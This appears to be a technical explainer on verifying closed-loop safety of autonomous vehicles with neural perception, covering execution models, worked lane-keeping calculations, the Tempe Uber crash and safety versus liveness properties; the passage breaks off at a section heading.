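# Closed-Loop Safety of Autonomous Systems with Learned Perception: Defining Executions and Checking That They Stay in a Safe Set

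## Why safety is judged on the whole feedback loop

Closed-loop safety verification is a field of engineering and computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a self-steering machine, such as a car, aircraft, drone or farm robot, will never enter an unsafe state. Many of these machines now interpret camera images with a neural network, a function with up to billions of numerical settings that engineers fit to example images rather than write by hand. The network makes mistakes that nobody can list in advance by reading its code. The field therefore studies which mistakes the rest of the machine can tolerate without entering an unsafe state.

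### Once round the loop

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) works out in detail the example of a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. At any moment the car has a *state*, which consists of its position and the direction it points, plus its speed in a fuller model. The *sensor*, here the camera, turns that state into an image. The image also depends on light, weather and road surface, which are *environment parameters* because they are not part of the state.

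The *perception module*, a neural network followed by some geometry, then reduces the 512 by 256 pixel image to a *percept* of two numbers, the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car and the lane. The *controller*, a few lines of ordinary code, computes a steering angle from the percept. It corrects the car's angle to the lane, adds a correction that grows with the distance from the centre, and caps the result at the steering limit. The *dynamics*, meaning the physics of a rolling car, then determine the car's state a fraction of a second later, and the camera takes its next image from there.

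The system has a state x, an environment e, a sensor s, a perception network h, a controller g and dynamics f. The next state is f(x, g(h(s(x, e)))), and repeating this step gives a sequence of states called an *execution*. The loop is *closed* because the network's output at one step helps determine the image it receives at the next. In open-loop, or offline, testing, developers run the network on recorded images, so its outputs don't affect later inputs. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that the same four components describe the lane-keeping assistants already on the road and an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

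### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually evaluate a perception network on a test set of labeled images that they kept out of training. The score counts or averages the errors on individual images, but safety depends heavily on how the errors follow one another and the states in which they occur.

Suppose the car travels at 30 km/h, its camera takes twenty images a second, and a single bad image puts the steering 2.5° off. The car covers about 40 centimetres before the next image, so the mistake moves it roughly two centimetres sideways. The next image shows the offset, and the controller steers back. Hsieh and colleagues give this smoothness of the physical world as a reason why an analysis of the whole system can disregard occasional misclassifications.

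A car that travels 2.5° off its line for 2.7 seconds ends up about a metre to the side. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) used this calculation to set a pass mark for three networks that turn camera images directly into steering angles, combining perception and control in one component. A network passed a scenario offline if its average steering error stayed below 2.5°, and passed in the loop if the simulated car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. Of 90 scenarios, one network, Autumn, passed 53 offline but failed 40 of those in the loop. The other two networks failed 57 of the 75 and 53 of the 66 scenarios they had passed offline. In one run, the car drifted more than 1.5 metres off centre even though the steering error was under 1° on every image.

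In that experiment, failing offline was a good predictor of failing in the loop. Only two scenarios failed offline and passed in the loop, both narrowly, on roads too short for the drift to develop. Passing offline was a poor predictor of passing in the loop. Autumn passed 16% of all scenarios in the loop (14 of 90), and only 25% of those it had passed offline (13 of 53). These counts depend on the offline threshold Ul Haq and colleagues chose, and a stricter one would have caught more of the failures. The correlation between the offline and in-the-loop measures doesn't depend on that threshold, and it was below 0.5 for every network.

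A persistent error does not always keep growing. If the percept always places the car 30 centimetres too far left, a controller like the one above brings the percept to zero and holds the car 30 centimetres to the right of centre, which is tolerable in a wide lane. An error whose size depends on the state is worse, because drifting can make the network less accurate, which allows more drifting.

The overall accuracy of TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network, hardly reflects its frequent errors near the edges of the taxiway. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, sorted 11,108 images into five bands across the taxiway and counted how often the network named the right band. It was right 84% of the time on the centre line, but 25% in the far-left band and 36% in the far-right band. For 38% of the far-left images it answered the centre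 line, which gives the controller no offset to correct. The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to training images taken mostly from aircraft that were following the line properly. Only 398 of the test images came from the far-left band, so classifying all of them correctly would raise overall accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Conditions matter in the same way. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found TaxiNet 91% accurate at estimating heading in bright images and 54% in dark ones. In their model of the loop, an aircraft that very probably starts centred and straight has at worst a 3% chance of straying too far over forty steps in bright light, and a 55% chance in the dark. For an aircraft that starts only near the centre, twenty bright steps followed by twenty dark ones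 give a worst-case probability of 37%, and the reverse order gives 57%. Starting in bright light gives the lower risk, presumably because the aircraft straightens itself out before the dark stretch begins.

The mismatch also appears in benchmarks of complete driving systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the distance between planned and reference paths with simulator driving scores for seven systems. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the seven pairs of figures it prints give a value closer to −0.14. The system with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score. Part of the explanation, given in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that offline tests evaluate a system in states an expert driver reached, while closed-loop tests evaluate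 it in states its own driving leads to.

Newer offline scores improve on older ones by checking a planned path for collisions and for leaving the road. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and a driving score in simulation, but they compared only eight systems. The driving score also rewards progress, and the system with the best collision figures came fifth on it, which they attribute to penalties for driving slowly. An offline score that ranks systems well is useful for choosing between them, but it does not establish that the top-ranked system stays in its lane.

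### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) includes a log of what the software computed before the collision.

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 107 metres, and the system recorded no sensor fault, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It assigned each object a class and predicted a path from the class and the object's earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assumed no destination for an object of class "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and so lost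 the evidence that she was moving sideways.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
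| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert; plan for gradual slowing |

Uber had added the one-second suppression of braking at the end because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in. When the second was up, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only when it could prevent a collision entirely. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

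The braking limits in the NTSB's report show how much the lost seconds mattered. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was roughly 48 metres from the point of collision 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would still have left room to stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop in time.

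Perception was not the only cause of the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during self-driving; in Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The car did not drift, as it did in the steering experiments. The perception errors were harmful because of the order in which they occurred and the rules that the rest of the software applied to them. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites the changing classifications to argue that perception metrics should give more weight to consistency over time.

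Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version and reported that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The newer version also included other changes and classified the pedestrian correctly, so the replay does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

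### Why not specify the network itself

Proving the network correct separately from the rest of the car would require a definition of correct output. For a lane detector, that would be a rule saying which arrays of pixels contain a lane and where. Nobody has such a rule, and one would be hard to write because paint fades, shadows can look like lines, and snow covers the markings. Existing tools for checking a network in isolation can prove something narrower, for instance that small changes to one particular image barely change the output, but not that the original output was right.

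The requirement on the car is much easier to write down. Its distance from the lane centre must never exceed a fixed number of metres. For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues took two limits from their industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35° of the line's direction. Both limits apply to physical quantities that one could measure directly.

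It is still sensible to require that the percept always lie within, say, 20 centimetres of the truth, and much later work builds on requirements of this kind. But Mitra and colleagues point out that such a requirement compares the network's output with the car's true position, rather than relating it to the network's input. The network never receives the true position, so the problem again includes the camera and the outside world.

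### Testing and verification

Engineers usually gain confidence in the whole loop by running it in simulation or on a road. Each run samples one behaviour. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes more than 1,000 simulated runs of an actual self-driving software stack with a hesitating pedestrian, which revealed several dozen safety violations. When the team repeated selected cases on a test track with a robotic dummy, they observed several unsafe runs and one collision. Testing is most useful when it finds concrete violations like these, which engineers can examine.

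A run without a violation proves much less than a run with one. Ul Haq and colleagues described their simulated world with 32 attributes, such as weather, road shape and traffic, which give more than 2³² combinations. At twenty minutes per simulation, trying them all would take one desktop computer over 160,000 years. Their 90 scenarios covered every pair of attribute values, a sensible way to limit the number of runs, but left almost all combinations untried. Road testing has the same weakness, even over many miles. Uber's test fleet, for example, had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

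Verification is meant to cover every behaviour at once. It replaces the running system with a mathematical model and proves that no sequence of states the model allows, from any permitted start, leaves the safe set. The result holds only for the model. Fremont and colleagues stress that such guarantees extend only to a specified operating environment, and in their own track tests the car's path differed noticeably from the simulated one even where the overall behaviour agreed. A proof about a bad model may be less useful than a day of track testing, so people who verify these systems also continue to test them.

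This work combines two older fields. Program verification, a branch of computer science, proves that software never reaches a forbidden condition, often by finding a property that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. Control theory, a branch of engineering, uses the equations of motion to determine whether feedback keeps a physical system near its target despite disturbances. A self-steering car needs both because it is a physical system controlled by software. Hsieh and colleagues, for example, check their lane-keeping system with CBMC, a program analysis tool. Neither field had a ready model of the camera and the network, but Mitra and colleagues observe that once the perception error is bounded, decades of existing techniques apply to the rest of the loop.

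## Writing down the system and its executions

Proving that a car stays in its lane requires a mathematical model of the car. Hsieh and colleagues model the four parts of the loop as functions, each with a fixed kind of input and output.

| Function | Input | Output | Size in the lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor s | State in X, environment in E | Image in P | 3 numbers and the conditions in, 393,216 colour values out |
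| Perception h | Image in P | Percept in Z | 393,216 in, 2 out |
| Controller g | Percept in Z | Action in U | 2 in, 1 out |
| Dynamics f | State in X, action in U | State in X | 4 in, 3 out |

Chained together, they give the one-step rule introduced earlier, now with the time steps marked:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e))))

Because all four parts are functions, an initial state x(0) and an environment e determine a single execution x(0), x(1), x(2), and so on.

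Engineers know much more about f and g than about h. They wrote g themselves and took f from a textbook. They have every parameter of h, but in practice they learn how it behaves mostly by running it on images. Tools can also compute bounds on the outputs of some networks.

There is no usable formula for s, because it would have to give the colour of every pixel as a function of the car's position, the paint, the sun and the damp on the asphalt. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about s. They can still sample it by rendering the picture for a simulated car in a chosen state and light. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, divide the loop in the same place, treating the controller and dynamics as known and sensing and perception as a black box.

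The table also suggests a way around the problem. The combined function h(s(x, e)) maps three numbers and the conditions to two numbers, and the enormous image is only an intermediate step. Many verification methods therefore replace the pair s and h with something simpler and never describe the image.

The sensor doesn't have to be only a camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, study a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. The network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and the controller receives the true speed directly. In the greyscale version, s therefore outputs 1,025 numbers, one of them the speed. (Letters differ between papers. Akinwande and colleagues write h for the sensor, and Peper and colleagues write g for it.)

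### A car on a straight road

The lane-keeping example from Hsieh and colleagues is small enough to write out in full. Let the road be straight, and let the state be (r, y, θ), where r is the position of the centre of the front axle along the road, y is how far that point is to the left of the lane centre, and θ is the angle between the car and the road, positive when the car points left. The action is the steering angle δ, also positive to the left.

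For f they use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the model assumes that the wheels never slip. One step of length ΔT is then:

r(t+1) = r(t) + v cos(θ(t) + δ(t)) ΔT

y(t+1) = y(t) + v sin(θ(t) + δ(t)) ΔT

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (v / L) sin(δ(t)) ΔT

The front axle moves in the direction the front wheels point, at an angle θ + δ to the road. The component of its velocity perpendicular to the car's body, v sin δ, turns the body around the rear axle, a distance L behind. The constants describe the Polaris GEM e2, a small electric cart. Its speed v is 2.8 m/s, its wheelbase L is 1.75 m, and each time step lasts 0.1 s.

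The controller is the Stanley rule, which engineers published in 2007 for off-road driving. It takes a percept (d, ψ), made up of a distance from the lane centre and a heading difference, and computes

δ = ψ + arctan(K d / v)

with K = 0.45, and caps the result at 0.61 radians (35°) either way. The ψ term turns the wheels parallel to the lane, and the arctan term then points them towards the centre line.

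The car steers back to the lane centre only if d = −y and ψ = −θ, so that a car on the left gets a negative d and steers right. Hsieh and colleagues describe d as the distance from the lane centre to the car, which a reader might take to be +y. With d = +y and everything else unchanged, a car that starts 1 metre left of centre steers further left and crosses the lane boundary, 2 metres from the centre, on the 17th step.

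The paper's appendix has a related slip. It gives the value that ψ approaches as arctan(K d / v), but the equation just above implies −arctan(K d / v). Neither problem affects the method, but a verifier that used the wrong sign would check dynamics that differ from the car's. Computing a few steps by hand is an easy way to catch this.

### Two runs computed by hand

In the first case, perception is perfect and the car starts 1 metre left of centre, pointing straight ahead. The percept is d = −1 and ψ = 0. The steering angle is arctan(−0.45 × 1 / 2.8), which is −9.13°. In a tenth of a second the front axle travels 0.28 metres in that direction, moving 0.28 × sin(9.13°) = 0.044 metres to the right. The car is now at y = 0.956 and points 1.45° to the right.

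The second run adds the constant error described earlier, which places the car 30 cm too far left, so d = −(y + 0.3). The heading difference is still exact.

| Step | y, perfect (m) | Heading | Steering | y, biased (m) | Heading | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.00° | −9.13° | 1.000 | 0.00° | −11.80° |
| 1 | 0.956 | −1.45° | −7.28° | 0.943 | −1.87° | −9.42° |
| 2 | 0.913 | −2.62° | −5.73° | 0.888 | −3.38° | −7.43° |
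| 3 | 0.872 | −3.53° | −4.45° | 0.835 | −4.56° | −5.78° |
| 4 | 0.834 | −4.24° | −3.39° | 0.785 | −5.48° | −4.41° |
| 5 | 0.796 | −4.78° | −2.51° | 0.737 | −6.19° | −3.27° |

With perfect perception, the car is 10 cm from the centre after 5 seconds and 1 cm from it after 10. The biased car moves towards the centre faster at first and crosses it after about 3.3 seconds. After 10 seconds it is 29 cm to the right of centre, and it settles at 30 cm.

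The algebra explains both runs. As long as the steering stays below its cap, the heading cancels out of the sum θ + δ, because ψ = −θ. What remains is an equation for y alone:

y(t+1) = y(t) − K ΔT y(t) / √(1 + (K y(t) / v)²)

The square root is close to 1 inside the lane, so each step multiplies the distance by roughly 0.955. The bias replaces y with y + 0.3 everywhere on the right-hand side except in the leading y(t), so y + 0.3 shrinks in exactly the same way and y ends at −0.3. In both runs, the steering stays below its cap for all the starts Hsieh and colleagues consider, which are within 1.2 metres of the centre and 15° of straight.

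An error in the heading estimate also changes where the car settles. The car can only settle where its heading is zero and its wheels are straight, so the arctan term has to cancel the error. If the estimate is off by an angle b, the car settles (v / K) tan b from the centre. This is about 11 cm per degree. A 5° error displaces the car by 54 cm, more than the 30 cm distance error did.

A constant bias is the simplest case. If the distance error varies with y, the car may have several resting points, because it rests wherever the percept is (0, 0). If the network outputs "centred" across a whole strip of road, as TaxiNet did for many of its far-left images, the car can rest at any point in that strip.

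The lane-detection network in this car has a bias. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (the 2022 journal version), Hsieh, Li and colleagues simulated the loop 50 times with the real network and compared the results with perfect perception from the same starting points. The tracking error with the network was biased relative to the error with perfect perception. Each run started 60 to 90 cm from the centre and lasted 3 seconds, which is too short to show where the car settles. By the equation above, a car with perfect perception that starts at 90 cm is still about 23 cm off after 3 seconds.

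### What the environment may do during a run

In the definition above, e has no time index, so the lighting and the road surface stay the same for the whole run. Hsieh and colleagues define an execution this way, although they point out that real conditions may change over time. With e fixed, there is exactly one execution for each pair of initial state and environment.

Akinwande and colleagues let the environment change at every step. The next state can be any member of the set

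{ f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e)))) : e in E }

so one initial state leads to many executions. They include all the fixed-environment executions, because an environment that may change may also stay the same. A proof for the changing environment therefore covers the fixed one, but the reverse is false.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that in morning light the network estimates the lane-keeping car's position as 2.5 metres too far right, but only while the car is within a metre of the centre. In evening light it makes the same mistake, but only when the car is more than a metre from the centre. A car that starts near the centre is safe in the morning, since it drifts left to about a metre and then gets correct percepts that bring it back. It is also safe in the evening, because it stays too close to the centre for the mistake to occur. But if the light changes from morning to evening just after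 the car passes the one-metre mark, the car leaves the lane, and a proof that assumes a fixed environment would not reveal this failure.

Allowing any change at any step also admits sequences that cannot happen. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, the environment is the height of the sun, from the horizon to straight overhead. Akinwande and colleagues drew one height for each run when they collected training images. In the system they verify, the height can change at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to straight overhead in a twentieth of a second. A proof of safety is still valid, but the check may fail on a system that is actually safe, and an unsafe execution may depend on changes in the sun's height that cannot happen.

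A middle way is to make the environment part of the state and give it its own dynamics. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) models the environment with hidden variables that change from step to step according to a transition rule. Such a rule can, for example, limit how fast daylight fades.

Peper and colleagues instead draw the environment at random at every step, from an unknown distribution that they can only sample. They define an execution as a random pair of sequences, the true states and the estimated states. Because an unsafe execution may exist but be extremely rare, the natural question is how probable unsafe executions are, not only whether one exists.

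The results depend heavily on how often the model draws its random values. Suppose the lane-keeping car's distance error is either +30 cm or −30 cm, with equal probability. If the model draws the error once, at the start, the car always ends up 30 cm from the centre. If it draws a new error at every step, the errors mostly cancel, and the car's position eventually varies around the centre with a standard deviation of about 4.6 cm. Sun glare and worn paint last for many images in a row, so drawing errors independently at each step can make a system look much safer than it is. A model of such lasting conditions should either draw them once per run or include them in the state.

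### Disturbances

The dynamics so far are also a function. The same state and the same action always lead to the same next state, which is not true of a real car in a crosswind. Hsieh and colleagues remark that one can replace the function with a relation, meaning a rule that allows several next states, without much change to their method. The usual way is to add a disturbance w that may take any value in some set W:

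x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e)))) + w(t)

Suppose wind and road camber can push the lane-keeping car up to 1 cm sideways in each step. With perfect perception, the car still closes 4.5% of its distance from the centre per step. The largest push and the correction balance at 1 / 0.045 ≈ 22 cm from the centre, so a car that starts within that distance stays within it.

A relation can also account for physical effects without modelling them in detail. Astorga and colleagues give the example of a car that may skid by up to some amount, so the modeller doesn't have to describe how wet the road is. The proof then covers every road on which the car skids no more than that amount. A higher limit on skidding covers more roads but makes the proof harder to find.

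The general model of Akinwande and colleagues also includes a disturbance term, but they set it to zero in both case studies. Their results therefore cover variation in the camera images but not in how the vehicle responds.

A transition relation allows too many executions to check one at a time. Even if the wind had only two settings, fifty steps from a single initial state would give 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵. Verification methods therefore have to reason about sets of states instead.

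### What belongs in the state

The state must contain everything the next step depends on, apart from the environment and any disturbance. A proposed list of state variables is incomplete if two runs can agree on all of them at some moment, have the same environment and disturbances from then on, and still continue differently.

Memory in the software is easy to overlook. Many systems smooth their percepts before acting on them, for example by computing

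m(t+1) = 0.8 m(t) + 0.2 h(s(x(t), e))

and steering by m(t+1). Take two cars that are both half a metre left of centre and pointing the same way, one of which has just come from the centre and the other from a metre out. Their filters hold different values, so they steer differently. The state therefore has to be (x, m), and the set of permitted starts has to say what m may be when the system switches on. The same goes for a network that carries information from one image to the next. Uber's software in the Tempe crash also had this kind of memory, in the earlier positions it kept for each object.

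Astorga and colleagues allow the controller a state of its own for such purposes. They also add variables to the state so that a requirement comparing two successive states becomes a condition on one. For example, if the state includes a car's previous position, a single state is enough to check whether the car is closer to the centre than it was one step ago.

The lane-keeping model itself omits an important variable, the current angle of the wheels, and so lets them jump to any angle at once. If the car starts 1.2 metres left of centre, pointing 15° left of the lane direction, the Stanley rule gives about 26° of right steering. The model applies this immediately, and the front axle moves towards the centre from the first step. With perfect perception, the distance from the centre never grows in this model for any heading within 15° of the lane direction.

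Real wheels take time to turn. If they turn at 30° per second, the same car first drifts another 12 cm outwards, so the distance grows even though it never does in the model. *Real-Time Constrained Trajectory Planning and Vehicle Control for Proactive Autonomous Driving* (2019) avoids this error by using a version of the bicycle model with six state variables, including the speed, the steering angle and its rate of change.

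Delay causes a similar problem. The equations assume that the car takes a picture, runs the network and steers, all before it moves. If the wheels start straight and the command takes 0.3 seconds to reach them, the car in the last example travels 84 cm at 15° before the wheels turn, which takes it 22 cm further out. To model this delay, we store the last three steering commands in the state and apply the oldest. The state then has six numbers instead of three, and most verification methods are slower with larger states.

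The kinematic bicycle model assumes that tyres don't slip or skid. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) warns that a planner based on this model can therefore produce paths that no real car could follow. By contrast, the 2019 paper on proactive driving chose this kind of model for city driving, on the grounds that it was about as accurate as a model with tyre forces in the scenarios considered.

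These positions are compatible, because the answer depends on speed. With its wheels turned fully at 2.8 m/s, the cart in the model accelerates sideways at about 2.6 m/s², which ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. At 8.3 m/s (30 km/h), the same equations give 23 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary tyres would slide at a much lower acceleration, and modelling the slide would require adding the vehicle's sideways speed and rate of turn as state variables.

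### The length of a step

A car moves continuously, but the equations update its state only every tenth of a second. In a continuous-time model, an execution is a curve instead of a sequence, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The difference is small for the lane-keeping car. After 5 seconds of perfect perception, the car is 10.1 cm from the centre in the stepwise model and 10.6 cm in a continuous model where the steering also adjusts continuously.

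Small differences between continuous and discrete time can still matter to a proof. Hsieh, Li and colleagues argue that in continuous time the car's distance from the centre line always shrinks, but they caution that in discrete time the car can cross the line in one step and end up further away on the other side. This doesn't happen with their constants and perfect perception, because each step removes only 4.5% of the distance. It does happen with the 30 cm bias, where a car 5 mm left of centre moves 14 mm to the right in the next step and ends up 9 mm right of centre.

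Many systems mix continuous and discrete time, because a computer updates the controls at intervals and the vehicle keeps moving in between. In the aircraft-taxiing benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues describe, the steering angle changes once a second and the physics advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. Each steering angle therefore applies for twenty steps, during which the aircraft rolls 5 metres.

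Position and heading then do not determine the next state, which also depends on the steering angle currently held and the time since the last update. One can either add both to the state or define a step as the full second between updates. The one-step formula for this benchmark in Akinwande et al. computes the steering from the current image, and the rule that the angle is held appears only in the text. A check that used the formula alone would therefore analyze an aircraft that updates its steering twenty times as often as the one in the benchmark.

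An execution can also miss a collision if its steps are long, because it lists only the states at the ends of steps. In the braking benchmark the car may approach at 30 m/s, which is 1.5 metres per step at twenty steps a second. If the unsafe set were an obstacle half a metre thick, the car could be in front of it at one step and behind it at the next, and the execution would contain no unsafe state. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by counting every distance of zero or less as unsafe, so a car that has passed through the obstacle is still in the unsafe set.

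That solution works for an obstacle that blocks the road, but not for a post that the car may drive around. For the post, one can enlarge the unsafe region on all sides by a margin of half the distance the car travels in a step. Every point on the path is within that distance of a listed position, so if the path touches the post, at least one listed position lies inside the enlarged region. The margin is 75 cm at 30 m/s and twenty steps a second, and 14 cm for the cart at 2.8 m/s and ten steps a second. A shorter step reduces the margin, but the proof must cover more steps for the same stretch of road.

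## Stating what must stay safe, from where and under which conditions

The safety claim for a closed loop fits on one line once somebody has chosen three sets. The *initial set* X₀ contains the states from which the system may start, E₀ contains the environments it may meet, and the *unsafe set* U contains the states it must never enter. The *safe set* is everything outside U. The claim is then:

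for every x(0) in X₀, every e in E₀ and every t = 0, 1, 2, …, the state x(t) is in the safe set.

The table gives the choices Hsieh and colleagues make for the lane-keeping car and those Akinwande and colleagues list for the taxiing and braking benchmarks.

| | Lane-keeping car | Taxiing aircraft | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Within 1.2 m of the centre and 15° of straight | Within 10 m and 10° | 0 to 60 m from the obstacle, at 0 to 30 m/s |
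| Unsafe | More than 2.0 m from the centre | More than 10 m from the centre | Distance of zero or less |
| Environments | Straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day or at dawn | Whatever varies between images from the same state | Lighting and weather |
| Time | Unlimited | 16 s | 11.9 s |
| Goal | None | None | Come to a stop |

The limit of 2.0 metres is half the width of the lane, but y is the position of the centre of the front axle, so at y = 2.0 half the car is already in the next lane. If the car is 1.4 metres wide, its outer wheels cross the line at about y = 1.3, and a claim meant to keep the whole car in its lane would have to use that limit. The car with slow-turning wheels from the previous section, starting at 1.2 metres and drifting 12 cm outwards, would reach 1.32 metres and violate the stricter claim even with perfect perception.

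### What each "every" costs

X₀ is the set of states the system may be in when it takes over, for example when a driver switches on lane keeping. It contains infinitely many states, so a verifier has to handle whole regions at once. Bounding the probability that a random start is safe is easier than proving that every start is safe. In the greyscale braking benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues divided the starts into 10,000 equal cells and replaced the camera with a learned model. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision from somewhere in each of the other 3,464, so the claim about every start is false. But if all starts in X₀ are equally likely, a random one is safe with a probability of at least 65%. If most cars start slowly and far away, the figure could be close to 100% for the same car and network. The probability therefore depends on the assumed distribution of starts, and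 it can be high even though some particular start always ends in a collision.

The "every environment" part of the claim is the hardest to prove, because it requires knowing what the network outputs in all conditions in E₀. Hsieh and colleagues consider it unreasonable to seek a method that proves the full claim for a real camera and network. They instead prove it for an approximation of perception and measure statistically how well the approximation fits. Checking only typical conditions would miss failures like TaxiNet's in the dark.

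Because safety must hold at "every step" and there is no last step, a proof can't just compute states one after another. It needs an argument that covers all later steps together, for example by finding a set of states that the system never leaves. The quantifier is also easy to write incorrectly. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe run by a condition on all i in {0, H}, where H is the final step. This clearly means every step from 0 to H, but read literally it covers only the first and last states, so a car that left its lane and came back would count as safe.

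### Safety, goals and deadlines

In computer science, "safety" has a precise meaning that goes back to work by Leslie Lamport in 1977. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as the set of executions that satisfy it. It is a *safety property* if every execution that violates it does so by some identifiable step, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Staying in the lane is a safety property because if y exceeds 2.0 metres at step 57, nothing the car does afterwards can make the claim true. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, takes the shortest opening part of the execution that violates the property and identifies its last step as the one at fault.

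A single finite run can therefore refute a safety claim, which is why simulations and road tests are useful for refuting such claims. No finite run can refute the claim "the car eventually returns to the lane centre", because a car that has been off centre for an hour may still return in the next minute. Alpern and Schneider call this a *liveness property*, meaning that every finite run can continue in some way that satisfies it. They proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

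Safety on its own can be trivial to achieve. In *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport gives the example of programs that must not use a shared resource at the same time. They meet this requirement if none of them ever uses the resource. Likewise, a car can stay in its lane by remaining parked there. A *reach-avoid* claim excludes such solutions by also requiring the system to reach a goal set while avoiding U.

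Versions of reach-avoid differ in what they allow after the system reaches the goal. Alpern and Schneider discuss an "until" property that restricts only the states before the goal, so a car could stop, then roll into the obstacle, and still satisfy it. Akinwande and colleagues forbid a collision at every step of the time window. Their description in words allows each run to reach the goal at its own time, but their formula is stricter and requires a single step at which the car has reached the goal under all environmental conditions. The two requirements are equivalent for the braking car, because a stopped car in this model never moves forward again, so all runs are at the goal once the slowest one reaches it.

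The goal in that benchmark excludes nothing, because the model slows the car at 2.53 m/s² even when the controller doesn't brake, so every car stops within the window whatever the network does. Full braking from the first step also satisfies the claim wherever any controller can. In the setup used by Ghosh and colleagues, the car has to stop before a row of traffic cones while a second car follows it. Being hit from behind also counts as unsafe, which rules out needlessly hard braking.

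Adding a deadline to a goal makes it a safety property, because a run that hasn't reached the goal by the deadline has failed. In the lane-keeping study by Ghosh and colleagues, the car starts within 0.4 metres of the centre and must stay within 1 metre of it. It must also get to within 0.3 metres of the centre and about 6° of straight in 4 seconds. One could instead define a safe set that shrinks at 4 seconds. This is slightly stricter, because it rejects a car that enters the narrower band at 2 seconds but is outside it again at the deadline.

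### How long the claim has to last

Many checks cover a limited number of steps, partly because approximation errors build up from one step to the next. Whether this limit weakens the safety claim depends on the system.

For the braking car, the finite window loses nothing, because a car that is safe for 11.9 seconds is safe forever. The window is 238 steps long, and step 238 is the first by which a car that starts at 30 m/s and never brakes must have stopped. After that, the distance to the obstacle cannot shrink.

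The taxiing window is much less informative. In 16 seconds at 5 m/s, the aircraft covers 80 metres. Suppose it starts on the centre line, pointing 7° to one side, and the controller never steers. When the window ends, the aircraft is 9.75 metres off the line, which counts as safe, but it leaves the runway less than half a second later.

The lane-keeping car can also drift too slowly for a short horizon to include the failure. If the heading estimate is always 18° off, the car's resting point is 2.02 metres from the centre by the formula in the previous section, just outside the lane's 2.0 metre limit. A car that starts 1.2 metres out on that side takes about 8.7 seconds to cross the limit. The claim is true for every permitted start with a horizon of 5 seconds, but false with a horizon of 10 seconds. A short horizon is enough if every execution is back inside X₀ when the horizon ends, because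 the same claim then applies again from there.

### The operational design domain as a set

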